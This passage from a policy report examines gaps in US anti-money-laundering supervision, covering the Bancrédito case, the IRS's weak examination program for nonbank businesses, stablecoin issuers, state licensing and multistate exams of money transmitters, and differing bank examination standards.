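Bancrédito had rules and an active examiner, but OCIF did not get it to comply. In March 2016, five months after the consent order, OCIF even allowed the bank to offer accounts to foreign banks. One Panamanian bank moved more than $100 million through Bancrédito between 2014 and 2019. FinCEN's order describes OCIF's examinations in detail but does not mention any by the IRS, which was the federal examiner for banks of this kind.

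Bancrédito's conduct did not change when the federal program rule began to apply in March 2021 either. Customers on whom it had already filed SARs went on to make over $100 million in suspicious transactions, which it failed to report on time. The bank began a voluntary liquidation in 2022, OCIF appointed a receiver in January 2023, and the bank surrendered its license.

The order covers conduct from October 2015 to May 2022, but because no federal rule applied earlier, FinCEN could charge the program violation for only the last 14 months. At the maximum rate of $67,544 a day, it could have imposed a penalty of about $29 million for those months alone. It imposed roughly half that for all the violations together, so the lack of an earlier rule probably did not reduce the fine. An earlier rule might have led FinCEN to act sooner, but the order does not show that it would have.

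FinCEN's documents are also inconsistent about another of the bank's duties. In its 2020 rule, FinCEN said the due diligence requirement for foreign banks' accounts covered only federally insured banks and credit unions and certain federally regulated trust companies, but in its 2023 order it held Bancrédito to that requirement from October 2016. A bank without a federal regulator could reasonably have been unsure which rules applied to it, though that would not excuse failing to file SARs.

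### Dealers the IRS had not identified

Dealers in precious metals, stones and jewels have had a program rule since 2005, and the IRS is responsible for examining them. In 2009 GAO found that the IRS had not identified all of these dealers, or all of the other nonbank businesses that were new to its examination program. An agency with an incomplete list cannot choose sensibly whom to examine, and it is unlikely to examine businesses it doesn't know about.

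MSBs are easier to find, because they must register with the Treasury and many need state licenses. Even so, the IRS's database listed only about 107,000 possible nonbank financial institutions in 2005, when FinCEN thought there could be 200,000 MSBs alone. By June 2008 it listed more than 200,000 MSB locations. The IRS found most of the additions itself, and FinCEN helped by searching banks' SARs for mentions of unregistered MSBs. The agencies could have looked for jewelry dealers in a similar way, though a bank has less reason to report a dealer that has no duty to register.

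This gap may still exist. FinCEN used Census Bureau industry codes to estimate the number of dealers in 2026, which suggests that it still had no complete register. GAO's finding shows a weakness in supervision, but GAO did not link the missing list to any particular laundering case, and any resulting harm is undocumented.

### Stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act

A payment stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025 to regulate companies that issue these tokens. The act makes permitted issuers financial institutions under the BSA and requires them to run AML programs. It also directs the Treasury to write AML rules suited to the issuers' size and complexity. FinCEN's general program proposal of April 2026 does not list stablecoin issuers as a separate industry.

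Congress also decided who would supervise the issuers. A subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union answers to the parent's federal regulator, and the OCC supervises nonbank issuers that choose a federal license. An issuer with no more than $10 billion in stablecoins outstanding may choose state supervision instead, if the state's regime is substantially similar to the federal one.

For issuers with a federal supervisor, the BSA examiner is fairly clear, because the Treasury delegates BSA examination to the federal agency that examines a firm for safety and soundness. A state-supervised issuer would apparently be examined by the state under state law and by the IRS under the BSA, unless the Treasury assigns the BSA work to another agency. If the issuer outgrew the $10 billion limit and moved to federal supervision, its BSA examination would move to the new supervisor too.

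Stablecoin issuers are better covered than investment advisers or the banks exempted in 2002, because Congress gave them AML duties and a supervisor in the same law. A narrower uncertainty remains about the smaller, state-supervised issuers, whose federal examiner would be the IRS by default.

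## The Internal Revenue Service as examiner of nonbank businesses

The IRS is responsible for examining the roughly 354,000 businesses that no federal financial regulator supervises, from casinos and cryptocurrency exchanges to corner shops that cash checks. Federal auditors have reviewed the program repeatedly since 2004 and found that the IRS examined a small share of these businesses each year and that its examinations seldom led to a penalty.

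### Why a tax agency does this work

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. According to TIGTA's *Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact on Compliance* (2018), the Treasury originally delegated these examinations to the IRS in December 1992. The choice made some practical sense because the IRS already audited small businesses and its computing center in Detroit stored BSA reports for FinCEN. IRS criminal investigators also used those reports more than any other agency did. In fiscal year 2005 they made about 57 percent of the more than 1.5 million queries of the database, GAO reported in December 2006.

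The IRS's tax files are much less useful for this purpose. The law bars the agency from using tax returns for nontax work, with a few exceptions that do not include BSA examinations. Some IRS officials told GAO that returns might reveal MSBs they didn't know about, but the IRS had no evidence of how many it would find and had not decided whether to ask Congress for an exception. *Examination Case Selection (ECS)* (2022), a chapter of the IRS staff manual, still included the ban. A BSA examiner who notices signs of unpaid tax can, however, refer the business or its customers to a tax examiner.

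Until 2004 the IRS had no examiners who worked only on the BSA. Tax examiners did this work alongside tax audits and collections. In October 2004 the IRS set up a separate BSA office and assigned it more than 300 staff in 33 field offices.

### How an examination works

A grocery store that starts cashing checks for more than $1,000 becomes an MSB. The IRS might learn of the store from a state licensing agency, the police, reports filed by the store's bank, or an examiner who notices it while visiting a competitor. The IRS then adds the store to its Title 31 database, named after the part of the U.S. Code that contains most of the BSA, and sends the owner Letter 1052, which explains the store's duties.

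A coordinator then decides whether to select the store for examination. The manual's risk factors include past violations, unusual patterns in the store's reports, signs of unusual cash activity in its bank's reports, and location in an area known for drug trafficking or financial crime. The coordinator documents the reasons, gets a manager's agreement, and asks the IRS's criminal investigators to clear the case. Staff then assemble a file for the examiner, including any earlier letter about violations.

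The examiner looks for weaknesses in the store's AML program and for missing records or reports, and also teaches the owner what the rules require. In fiscal year 2005 the average case took 49 hours. If the examiner finds no violations, the IRS sends the store a letter saying so. Otherwise it usually sends Letter 1112, the letter of noncompliance, which lists the violations. It may also enclose recommendations and a statement for the owner to sign. GAO reported in 2009 that the IRS would generally examine the store again within 12 months to see whether the owner had fixed the problems.

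The IRS can refer a serious case to FinCEN for a penalty. Under IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act Penalties* (2019), the general standard for referral is "significant" violations or program deficiencies, and examiners are told to consider signs of willfulness. The examiner and a manager propose the referral, and an IRS policy analyst decides whether to forward it. IRS's *Introduction and Program Structure* (2025) requires field staff to contact FinCEN through a liaison.

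FinCEN can fine the store, warn it, close the case or ask the IRS to examine the store again. If the examiner suspects a crime, the case can go to the IRS's criminal investigators instead of FinCEN, or to both.

### What GAO found in 2006 and 2009

TIGTA's *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Improve the Bank Secrecy Act Compliance Program* (2004) was an early warning about the IRS's program. Two years later, GAO reviewed performance data from the IRS's new office, compared estimates of the number of businesses, and interviewed officials. It concluded that the IRS had made several improvements but still lacked an effective compliance program.

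The IRS's list of money services businesses (MSBs) was incomplete. A consultant for FinCEN estimated in 1997 that there were about 158,000 MSBs, well above the number the IRS had found by 2005. Many were shops whose owners might not realize that the rules applied to them. IRS officials said they often had to examine a business to confirm whether it was covered.

GAO also criticized how the IRS chose businesses to examine. IRS managers and examiners had developed the risk factors from experience but had not tested whether those factors predicted violations. For individual tax returns, the IRS had tested its risk factors on a representative sample. It planned a similar study of MSBs, costing about $1.7 million, in which it would score a random sample for risk and then examine every business in the sample. GAO welcomed the study but noted that it would draw only on 59,701 possible MSBs that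 had filed or appeared in recent BSA reports. It would leave out all other MSBs, as well as casinos, jewelers and insurers.

GAO's two reports give these figures for the program. A dash means that they give no figure for that year.

| Fiscal year | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 3,481 | 3,712 | 8,516 | 9,238 |
| Businesses sent a letter of noncompliance | – | – | 5,794 | 5,768 |
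| Violations cited | – | – | 33,810 | 23,987 |
| Referrals to FinCEN | 8 | 10 | – | – |
| Referrals to IRS criminal investigators | 9 | 21 | – | – |
| Referrals to tax examiners | 1,663 | 1,572 | – | – |

The IRS more than doubled its examinations between 2005 and 2008. Violations per examination fell from about 4.0 in 2007 to 2.6 in 2008, which could reflect better compliance, a different mix of businesses examined, or a change in how the IRS counted violations. Failures in MSBs' AML programs were by far the most common violation in both years.

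The IRS would have needed to measure compliance in a representative sample over time to know whether it was improving. GAO pointed out in 2006 that the IRS had no such measure and no plans for one. The 2025 manual lists reports on hours, cases opened and closed, the share closed without action, and referrals to tax examiners and criminal investigators. It does not list a compliance rate or referrals to FinCEN, though the list may not be complete.

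FinCEN and the IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations in 2006. By early 2009 they had issued an examination manual for MSBs and completed a joint strategy for identifying and selecting nonbank businesses. In its 2009 report, GAO asked FinCEN to improve communication about the IRS's referrals and asked the IRS to coordinate its examination schedules with the states, and both agencies again agreed.

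### How often the IRS visits

Dividing the number of businesses by the number of examinations a year gives the average number of years between visits.

| Businesses counted | Number | Examinations a year | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS database, 2005 | 107,246 | 3,712 (2005) | 29 |
| High estimate of MSBs, 2005 | 200,000 | 3,712 (2005) | 54 |
| MSB locations in IRS database, June 2008 | more than 200,000 | 9,238 (2008) | at least 22 |
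| FinCEN's estimates, 2026 | about 354,000 | 7,080 (2016) | 50 |

Bank regulators, by comparison, review each bank's AML program every 12 to 18 months.

The calculation assumes that the counts are right, that both numbers stay constant, and that the IRS visits every business once before visiting any business again. None of these assumptions is quite true. TIGTA found errors and gaps in the IRS's database in 2018, as it had in a 2008 audit about tribal businesses. The last row is only a rough guide to the present because it combines a recent count of businesses with TIGTA's figure for examinations ten years earlier.

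Most of the 354,000 businesses are MSB agents. Because a principal and its agents share a program, it may be sensible for the IRS to examine the principal's headquarters and only some of the agents. Excluding agents, the average interval between examinations would be roughly nine to twelve years, depending on how many examinations were of agents.

The average time between examinations also differs greatly by industry. TIGTA's figures show 203 examinations of casinos and card clubs over fiscal years 2014 to 2016. At that rate, each of the 1,299 that FinCEN now counts would be examined about once every 19 years. For dealers in precious metals and jewels, the interval was about 120 years. The database showed no completed examinations of insurance companies in those three years, although the IRS had planned three. Some insurance examinations may have been recorded under another category.

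When the IRS selects businesses by risk, those it considers lower-risk wait longer than the overall average of 50 years between examinations. Suppose it examined 5,000 high-risk businesses every two years, which would take 2,500 of its 7,080 annual examinations. The other 349,000 businesses would then wait an average of 76 years, and many would close before being examined. Focusing on high-risk businesses could be a good use of limited staff if the IRS's risk factors worked well, but GAO criticized the IRS for not having tested them.

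The IRS appears to return to some businesses much more often than it would by chance. TIGTA found violations in 105 of a random sample of 140 examinations closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. Of those 105 businesses, 43 had already been examined at least once since fiscal year 2011. If the IRS had chosen at random from 200,000 businesses, only about one in six would have had an earlier examination.

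The fall in staffing has probably lengthened the intervals between examinations. The program had the equivalent of 376 full-time staff, including managers and office staff, in fiscal year 2014 and 288 in 2016, while its BSA examinations fell from 8,165 to 7,080. If it still had 288 staff, they would be about 3 percent of the federal examiners in FinCEN's 2026 estimate but responsible for nearly all the businesses.

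The IRS has since lost 25 percent of its workforce, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), though that figure does not show how many BSA examiners left. By March 2026 Congress had also withdrawn $53.4 billion of the $79 billion in extra funding it gave the agency in 2022, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026). If the program had kept its 2016 staff until 2025 and then lost a quarter of them, it could complete about 5,300 examinations a year at the same pace per examiner. The average interval between examinations would be about 67 years.

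### The 2018 finding of minimal impact

TIGTA's 2018 audit assessed whether the examinations led businesses to comply. In its sample, 105 businesses had a total of 383 violations. The IRS sent all 105 a letter of noncompliance and referred none to FinCEN for a penalty.

Of the 43 businesses with an earlier examination, 41 had violations both times, and 26 repeated the same violation. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration thought these 26 businesses' repeat violations appeared willful and that the IRS should have referred them. Some examiners said they had never referred a case to FinCEN, and two called the reviews a "waste of time" when they kept finding the same violations or minor ones.

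These figures are good evidence that a letter often failed to correct the problem. They do not show how common violations are among all the businesses the IRS examines, because it selects businesses partly for signs of risk. Past violations are one of those signs, so businesses that had improved may have been less likely to get another visit. TIGTA also had no comparison group of unexamined businesses.

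TIGTA blamed the weak results largely on the lack of penalties for negligent violations. At the time, FinCEN could fine a business up to $500 for each one, but in those three years the IRS referred no cases for such fines and FinCEN imposed none. TIGTA multiplied the violations in its sample by $500, projected the result to all 24,212 examinations, and estimated that the two agencies had passed up about $33 million in penalties (95 percent confidence interval, $17.9 million to $48.3 million).

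The IRS rejected that estimate, saying TIGTA had assumed that every violation deserved a penalty and had ignored both FinCEN's policy on minor violations and the legal exception for reasonable cause. This objection to the dollar figure seems fair, but it does not explain why so many businesses repeated their violations.

TIGTA also compared the labor cost of BSA examinations over the three years, about $84 million, with FinCEN's penalties for willful violations, which came to $29 million. This is a weak test of whether the examinations worked, because an examination that leads a business to comply brings in no penalty, and one large fine could make an ineffective program look profitable.

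The same IRS examiners also check whether car dealers and other businesses report large cash payments, and the tax code lets the IRS itself penalize those that don't. Over the same three years, the IRS closed 3,507 of these examinations and imposed penalties totaling $10.3 million in 1,733 of them. The IRS can therefore run a system of modest fines, though TIGTA did not test whether businesses complied better after paying one.

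TIGTA also found that examiners had not given businesses the standard notice of taxpayers' rights in 56 of the 78 cases it sampled. Some businesses paid their penalties immediately without learning that they could appeal. The IRS agreed to tell its examiners to send the notice.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS either seek authority from FinCEN to impose BSA penalties or move its staff to more productive work. The IRS disagreed, saying that the change would require a new regulation, which was outside its control, and that FinCEN intended to keep the power so that penalties would be consistent across agencies. FinCEN's managers told TIGTA the same and had no plans to change the arrangement. Consistency is a reasonable goal, but under this arrangement no business paid a penalty for a negligent violation in these years.

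### What became of the referrals

The IRS referred about 50 cases to FinCEN between the start of fiscal year 2006 and GAO's 2009 report. Examiners proposed another 116 referrals in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, fewer than one for every 200 examinations. TIGTA reviewed the status of those 116 as of the end of 2017.

| Status at the end of 2017 | Referrals |
|---|---|
| IRS analysts declined to forward it | 20 |
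| IRS analysts returned it to the examiner for more work | 15 |
| Still with IRS analysts | 1 |
| FinCEN imposed a penalty | 6 |
| FinCEN sent a warning letter | 11 |
| FinCEN took no action | 12 |
| Awaiting a decision by FinCEN | 49 |
| FinCEN declined it or returned it to the IRS | 2 |

Five of the penalties totaled about $21 million, so a referral could have serious consequences. But many cases sat for long periods at both agencies. IRS analysts took more than 180 days on 61 of the 80 referrals with usable dates, averaging 508 days on those 61. At least 35 cases had then been with FinCEN for over a year.

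FinCEN's managers said that a referral's age was the main reason they might not pursue it, and that many referrals were two to four years old when they arrived. IRS officials had told GAO that FinCEN took too long to respond, and FinCEN had answered that referrals often lacked information or supporting documents. The IRS's own analysts said in 2017 that examiners' errors were a significant problem. During these delays, a business could keep operating without correcting the violation.

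After GAO's 2009 report, the two agencies wrote a plan to improve referrals, which IRS examiners received in June 2011. The delays TIGTA measured came later, so the plan did not solve the problem. In 2017 the IRS gave its analysts a deadline of 180 business days to send most cases to FinCEN. TIGTA said 61 of the earlier cases would have missed this deadline, but it had counted calendar days instead of business days. Since 180 business days is more than eight months, some of those cases might have met the deadline, though the 38 that took over a year would not have. The IRS agreed to review the referral process.

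The split between the agencies created an extra handoff, but much of the delay occurred inside the IRS, before FinCEN had seen the case. The IRS also chose not to refer the 26 repeat violators in TIGTA's sample. FinCEN said it accepted every referral from the IRS, although it did not want minor violations.

Criminal referrals also produced few results. Examiners sent 40 cases to the IRS's criminal investigators in the same three years, and the investigators declined 25. They dropped seven of the remaining 15 and sent three to the Justice Department, which had not decided on any of them by February 2018. In nine of the 19 rejections that TIGTA reviewed, the case did not fit federal prosecutors' priorities, and in eight, money laundering was not clearly evident or the owner could plausibly claim not to know the rules.

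Referrals to tax examiners produced far more. Tax examiners closed 2,992 examinations that began with a BSA referral and assessed additional tax in 87 percent of them, totaling $226 million. By the end of 2017, taxpayers had fully paid assessments worth $77 million. Some of the assessments may have come from unrelated audits of the same taxpayers. In a separate audit, TIGTA (2018) recommended formal procedures for handling these referrals and tracking how long they took, and the IRS agreed. The program was useful for collecting tax, but these results are little evidence of whether it made businesses better at detecting laundering.

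### Cryptocurrency exchanges

The IRS examines cryptocurrency exchanges, like grocery stores that cash checks, because FinCEN classed them as money services businesses (MSBs). But an exchange can have far more customers than a shop. Coinbase had 5.9 million in 2017, when the IRS won a court case over access to some customer records for tax purposes.

The IRS first set a target for exchange examinations in fiscal year 2016, when it planned seven. It missed that target, and in 2017 it completed six of a planned 12. By August 2017 its database contained 115 potential cases, of which examiners had started only 10. At six a year, the IRS would have needed about 19 years to examine all 115. These figures are uncertain because the IRS's system could overwrite a business's original category when staff closed the case.

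In 2016, TIGTA recommended that the IRS include its BSA staff in planning its virtual currency strategy. The IRS agreed but had not included them by August 2017. In 2018, TIGTA recommended that the strategy take account of the BSA program's annual examination plans, and the IRS agreed again.

In a later audit, TIGTA reviewed the files of seven exchange examinations that BSA examiners had closed. It selected the seven by judgment, so they cannot show how well the IRS examined exchanges in general. In March 2022 the IRS added the role of virtual currency coordinator to its manual to help select exchange cases. TIGTA's *Virtual Currency Tax Compliance Enforcement Can Be Improved* (2024) dealt with whether people paid tax on their digital assets, and the IRS accepted all three of its recommendations. Better tax enforcement could raise revenue from an exchange's customers without showing whether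 the exchange reports suspicious transactions.

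## State licensing and examination of money transmitters and banks

A state may examine a money transmitter every year, while the IRS might not examine it for decades. State agencies that license these companies usually check their AML programs too, and unlike the IRS they can punish the violations they find. But a company licensed in 40 states has 40 regulators, each of which may examine the same program.

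### How a state agency comes to check a federal law

A state that charters a bank or licenses a money transmitter can take action against it for breaking state or federal law, and can revoke the license in serious cases. Its examiners therefore check compliance with all the laws that apply to the business, including the BSA. That authority comes from state law, as the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the national association of state financial regulators, noted in its comment letter *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). Several states have also added their own AML requirements, according to an earlier CSBS letter, *FinCEN No-Action Letter Process*.

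In 1992 Congress reinforced state licensing by making it a federal crime to run a money transmitting business without a license that state law requires.

### State-chartered banks

State agencies supervise 3,472 banks, which hold about a third of the industry's assets, according to CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*. State and federal examiners who take turns examining insured state banks, or examine them together, use the same BSA examination manual and generally share their working papers.

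State regulators supervised about 3,800 state-chartered banks in 2021 and conducted more than 1,000 BSA examinations of them. If every bank had one BSA review every 12 to 18 months, states handled at least 26 to 39 percent of the reviews. That may be less than the half they would have handled if they had strictly alternated with federal regulators.

GAO noted that in 2004 about a third of state banking departments reported that they did not examine for BSA compliance. If one of these departments alternated examinations with a federal agency on a 12-to-18-month schedule, and the agency made no extra visits, the bank would have had a BSA review only every two to three years. The survey counted departments, so it does not show how many banks were affected. State departments became more involved after 2004, and by 2009 FinCEN had information-sharing agreements with 46 state agencies that conducted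 AML examinations.

States have been less active in punishing banks. The Federal Reserve told GAO that it usually took enforcement actions jointly with state regulators, but several state officials reported taking few or no formal BSA actions of their own, especially against credit unions. The lack of state action matters more for state-chartered credit unions than for banks, because states conduct the credit unions' BSA examinations and federal examiners only sometimes join them.

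### Money transmitters

As of August 2024, every state except Montana required money transmitters to hold a license, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024). A company needs a separate license for each state where it does business. *The State of State Money Services Businesses Regulation & Supervision* (2016), by CSBS and the Money Transmitter Regulators Association (MTRA), a body of state officials, describes the application process. An applicant typically submits fingerprints, credit reports, financial statements, a business plan and a surety bond, which protects customers if the company fails to pay. Many states also require proof of an AML program and of registration with FinCEN. Those states can therefore review the program before the company handles any money, while the IRS examines businesses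 already operating.

Once licensed, the company reports regularly on its finances, agents and volume of transfers, and the state uses these reports to plan its examinations. Examiners check the company's risk assessment, its monitoring of agents, its cash and suspicious activity reports, its staff training and the independent review of its program. If they find violations, the state can negotiate a consent order with the company, order it to stop, fine it or revoke its license.

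In June 2026 Texas and Colorado reached a joint consent order with a money transmitter over alleged violations of BSA regulations and state law (National Law Review, *Texas and Colorado Enter Into a Joint AML Enforcement Action*, 2026). The order came 13 months after the states began their examination. That is faster than many IRS referrals to FinCEN, though one case does not show how quickly states usually act.

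State examinations only partly make up for the long intervals between IRS examinations. In early 2016, 456 money transmitters held state licenses, counting each corporate group once. That is a small fraction of the nearly 25,000 MSB principals in FinCEN's 2026 estimate, which includes check cashers and currency exchangers that only some states license. A grocery store that cashes checks in a state that doesn't license check cashers has no state examiner.

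### Overlap with the IRS

By October 2008 the IRS had agreements with 43 state regulators to exchange examination schedules every quarter. According to the IRS's data, only four of the 43 states had sent schedules, and 28 had not sent it any information about MSBs. The IRS sent the states annual work plans instead of schedules, and these gave the number of businesses it would examine but not their names. One state agency told GAO that it had examined MSBs and later learned that the IRS had examined them shortly before.

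IRS officials said quarterly schedules would be of little use because field managers received new cases as often as weekly and could decide when to start them. That objection is fair, but the IRS could instead have told the state each time it opened a case.

In the summer of 2008 the IRS and two states tested joint examinations. One state regulator saw an advantage in them because a state could use its own powers to punish violations for which the IRS could only send a letter. By May 2011 the IRS had finished its guidance on joint examinations, which included a standard format for requesting documents, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

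The overlap probably affected few businesses, because the IRS examined so few MSBs each year. Large transmitters were more likely to face it, because many states examined them, and any of those states might do so shortly before or after the IRS.

### The Money Remittances Improvement Act of 2014

Congress tried to reduce this overlap with the *Money Remittances Improvement Act of 2014*, which President Obama signed on August 8 of that year. The act lets the Treasury rely on state examinations and requires it to consult state agencies when it writes rules for doing so.

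Supporters hoped the act would also help transmitters keep their bank accounts. Many banks were closing the accounts of all MSBs, which CSBS and MTRA blamed partly on a misunderstanding of how closely states supervised MSBs. In *New Law Aims to Limit Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Burdens for Money Transmitters* (2014), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the act to reduce duplicate AML inquiries to both transmitters and their banks. The office of Congressman Erik Paulsen, one of the bill's original cosponsors, made a similar case in *Paulsen-Backed Money Remittances Improvement Act Signed Into Law*, citing immigrants who send money to relatives in countries such as Somalia, where there is no established banking system.

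The act allows the IRS to rely on state examinations but does not require it to, so the IRS can still examine a transmitter that a state has just examined. IRS examinations fell over the next two years, but the program's staff shrank faster, so the decline is not good evidence that the act spared businesses any examinations. The act also does not address repeated examinations by different states.

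### Shared licensing and joint examinations

States dealt with that repetition themselves, starting with licensing. In 2008 they launched the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, where companies apply for and renew licenses online, though each state still makes its own decision. Seven states later agreed to share part of the work, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. If one of them reviews an applicant's cybersecurity, business plan or background checks, the others must accept its findings. By 2025, 31 states had joined the agreement, but New York and Florida had not.

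States began to coordinate examinations in 2002 through an MTRA agreement. In 2012 they adopted CSBS's more detailed *Protocol for Performing Multi-State Examinations*, under which one team examines a company and writes one report for many states. In 2015 states reported 149 examinations of MSBs that operated in more than one state. States conducted 68 of these jointly, and a single state conducted each of the other 81.

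CSBS then developed One Company, One Exam, a program for the largest companies. In a 2020 pilot, five states examined a national money transmitter and 12 others accepted their report, according to CSBS's *MSB One Company, One Exam*, a presentation to regulators. States then extended the approach to 78 companies that each operated in at least 40 states, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms*. States conducted 85 coordinated MSB examinations in 2025.

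CSBS classed 48 percent of examinations as redundant in 2016, 32 percent in 2020 and 7 percent in 2021 through mid-November. For companies operating in 40 or more states, the figure was 5 percent in the 2025 annual report. The pandemic may have contributed to the fall in 2020 and 2021, but the low figure in 2025 suggests a lasting change. These are the state regulators' own figures, and they do not show whether redundant examinations have fallen as much for companies licensed in 10 or 15 states.

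### One transmitter licensed in 40 states

Suppose a company holds licenses in 40 states and runs one AML program for all of them. Under the old process, it would have applied to each state separately, and each could have examined it on its own schedule, requested its own documents and written its own report. If every state had examined it once every two years, its compliance officer would have explained the same monitoring system to an average of 20 teams a year.

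Most companies had far fewer visits than that. States reported 149 examinations in 2015 for a sector with more than 230 multistate money transmitters, or fewer than two for every three companies. CSBS and MTRA also stated that most licensed transmitters were examined every year, which is hard to reconcile with that number unless states left many examinations unreported.

If the company applied for its licenses today, at most 31 of its 40 states could belong to the licensing agreement. One state would review the shared parts of the application for all of those states, and at least nine others would do their own reviews. That would mean about 10 reviews of the shared parts instead of 40. Each state would still check any requirements of its own.

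A task force of ten state regulators schedules the company's examination during a quarterly call open to all participating states. The task force chooses a lead state, preferably not the one that led the company's last joint examination, and the lead state names an examiner in charge. That examiner organizes a team, which in 2021 included four states on average. The team aims to send the company one letter and one request for information. It then reviews the company's AML program and finances and discusses its findings with the company's managers at a closing meeting.

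The lead state has 30 days after the on-site work to send a draft report to the other states on the team, which have seven business days to comment. The company should receive the final report within 60 days of the closing meeting.

If four states form the examination team, the other 36 can accept its report, accept it with some additional work, or conduct their own examinations. Under the protocol, states outside the team should "strive to accept" other states' examinations and leave at least six months between separate on-site visits. But every state keeps its power to enforce its own laws. If the team finds that the company failed to file suspicious activity reports, any of the 40 states could still take action, though they should consult one another first. The IRS is not a party to the protocol and could also examine the company.

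The new process also makes the quality of that single examination more important. When many states examined the same program, a later team could catch a problem that an earlier one had missed. If 36 states accept one weak report, they all miss the problems its examiners missed. CSBS tries to reduce this risk by accrediting state agencies. One stated aim of its *MSB Accreditation Standards* (2022) is to make states more willing to accept each other's examinations. Agencies must renew their accreditation every five years, and CSBS accredited or re-accredited four MSB programs in 2025.

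### The model money transmission law

Differences in state licensing laws make joint examinations harder. In 2021 CSBS completed a model law, now called the Money Transmission Modernization Act, with input from industry. It sets common standards for a transmitter's net worth, its surety bond and the safe assets it must hold to cover customers' money. The act does less to standardize AML examinations, because the BSA is already the same in every state.

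By the end of 2025, 27 states had enacted the model law. By November 2026 the number had reached 31, including states that adopted only part of the law, according to CSBS's *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)* (2026). CSBS also reports that transmitters licensed in at least one of these states account for 99 percent of reported money transmission. That figure overstates how uniform the rules are, because the hypothetical company would count toward it even if only one of its 40 states had adopted the law.

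CSBS acknowledges that examiners apply the model law differently because states have adopted and interpreted it unevenly, and it has set up a process for issuing common guidance. The first guidance, issued in June 2025, explained how to treat virtual currency when calculating a company's net worth.

### Local knowledge and repeated examinations

State regulators argue that they see risks a federal agency could miss. Most state banking departments oversee both banks and MSBs, so they can follow a problem from a money transmitter to the bank that holds its accounts. They also handle consumer complaints and learn of new kinds of business through license applications. By 2016 about 44 states had licensed companies that used virtual currency, while the IRS was only beginning to plan examinations of cryptocurrency exchanges. Licensing meant that a regulator knew these companies existed, although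 a license does not prove that a company's AML program works.

States can also act early. In 2012, New York took action against the British bank Standard Chartered before federal agencies had settled with it. In 2013, states worked together when they suspected a money transmitter of misusing customers' funds.

Companies have objected mainly to repeated examinations. A lawyer for a group of money transmitters told Congress in 2012 that the growth of multistate examinations had been positive for the industry, and Western Union took part in the later pilot and supported its expansion. CSBS and MTRA selected these remarks, so they may not represent the whole industry. But CSBS's own estimate that 48 percent of examinations in 2016 were redundant suggests the complaint was justified.

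Local knowledge is most useful for judging a new applicant, a small company or a suspicious group of agents. It adds much less when a company runs its AML program from one headquarters, because each state's examiners would read the same policies. For such a company, one well-staffed examination could preserve most of the benefit of state supervision at a much lower cost.

A single examination can still be demanding. McDermott's *Beyond the statutory floor*, a law firm analysis of MTRA's examination manual, concludes that the financial review goes well beyond the tests in the statute, and that companies increasingly need governance, records and testing that can withstand an examiner's scrutiny. The manual follows a work program dated January 2026. Coordination can spare a company repeated visits, but it can also extend these expectations to every state that accepts the report.

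## One statute applied by different standards

If a business skips the independent test of its AML program, its industry determines which rule it has broken, and its examiner determines how closely anyone checks. One agency might call the lapse a violation and another a deficiency, and the response could range from a talk with the managers to a public order. These inconsistencies have separate causes, and some are deliberate.

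### Different rules for different industries

FinCEN writes separate BSA rules for different industries. When GAO counted violations in 2009, banks and broker-dealers had separate sections of the regulations for customer identification and for suspicious activity reports. The bank regulators and the securities SROs also have their own program rules. The SROs require brokers to have independent testing every year, while GAO's 2006 summary of the bank requirement includes an independent audit but gives no interval.

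Congress intended some of this variety, since the PATRIOT Act required FinCEN to consider whether its rules suited each kind of business. The bank regulators all enforce nearly the same program requirement, so comparing them is a better test of whether dividing supervision produces different standards.

### Examination procedures before and after 2005

Until 2005 each bank regulator had its own procedures for BSA examinations. There were five such regulators then, including the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings associations and was later abolished by Congress. For a review published in April 2006, GAO compared all five regulators' manuals, interviewed examiners and read the files of 138 examinations from January 2000 to June 2004. Every file involved at least one BSA violation, and the sample was too small to represent each agency's work.

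The regulators followed similar steps but differed over transaction testing, in which an examiner checks whether an institution properly recorded and reported a sample of real transactions. Without it, an examiner learns an institution's policies but not whether its staff follow them. The Federal Reserve required some testing in every examination, and the OCC required it at large banks. At smaller institutions, examiners from the OCC, FDIC, NCUA and OTS could decide whether to test.

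GAO found records of testing in 17 of the 18 Federal Reserve files, and fewer in the other agencies' files on small institutions. Some examiners may have run tests without recording them. Even so, a small state bank could expect a test if it belonged to the Federal Reserve System, but otherwise was tested only if its examiner chose to.

In March 2004 the FDIC's inspector general found that 45 of 72 state examination reports did not specifically address the BSA. Two months later the FDIC told its own examiners to conduct a BSA review alongside any state examination that did not include one. By November 2005, 45 state banking departments reported that they were checking BSA compliance.

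On June 30, 2005, the federal regulators issued a joint manual through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which sets uniform standards for federal examinations. FinCEN helped develop the manual, which made transaction testing compulsory in every examination, though examiners still decide how much to do. It also gave them a single process for assessing an institution's risk and a single list of points to check about the independent audit, such as whether the auditor was qualified. Previously, each regulator had used a different list.

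Federal and state examiners told GAO for its 2009 report that the manual had made examinations more consistent, and most of the industry officials GAO interviewed agreed. Some bankers thought examiners followed it too literally. An official at a small bank that filed very few suspicious activity reports complained that examiners had focused unnecessarily on its record keeping and on whether it filed on time.

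Most of this evidence is opinion. The regulators also reviewed the quality of their own examinations between 2005 and 2008 and generally found that examiners followed the guidance. But those reviews did not test whether two agencies would reach the same findings at the same bank.

The manual also covers only banks and credit unions. The SEC and FINRA prepared their own examination procedures for brokers in 2006, and the futures SROs have theirs. Neither set is public, although industry representatives have asked for their release. One industry official told GAO that when regulators of different industries reviewed the same AML procedure, one approved it and another asked for different wording. The official's account does not show whether the rules or the examiners caused the disagreement.

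### Violation or deficiency

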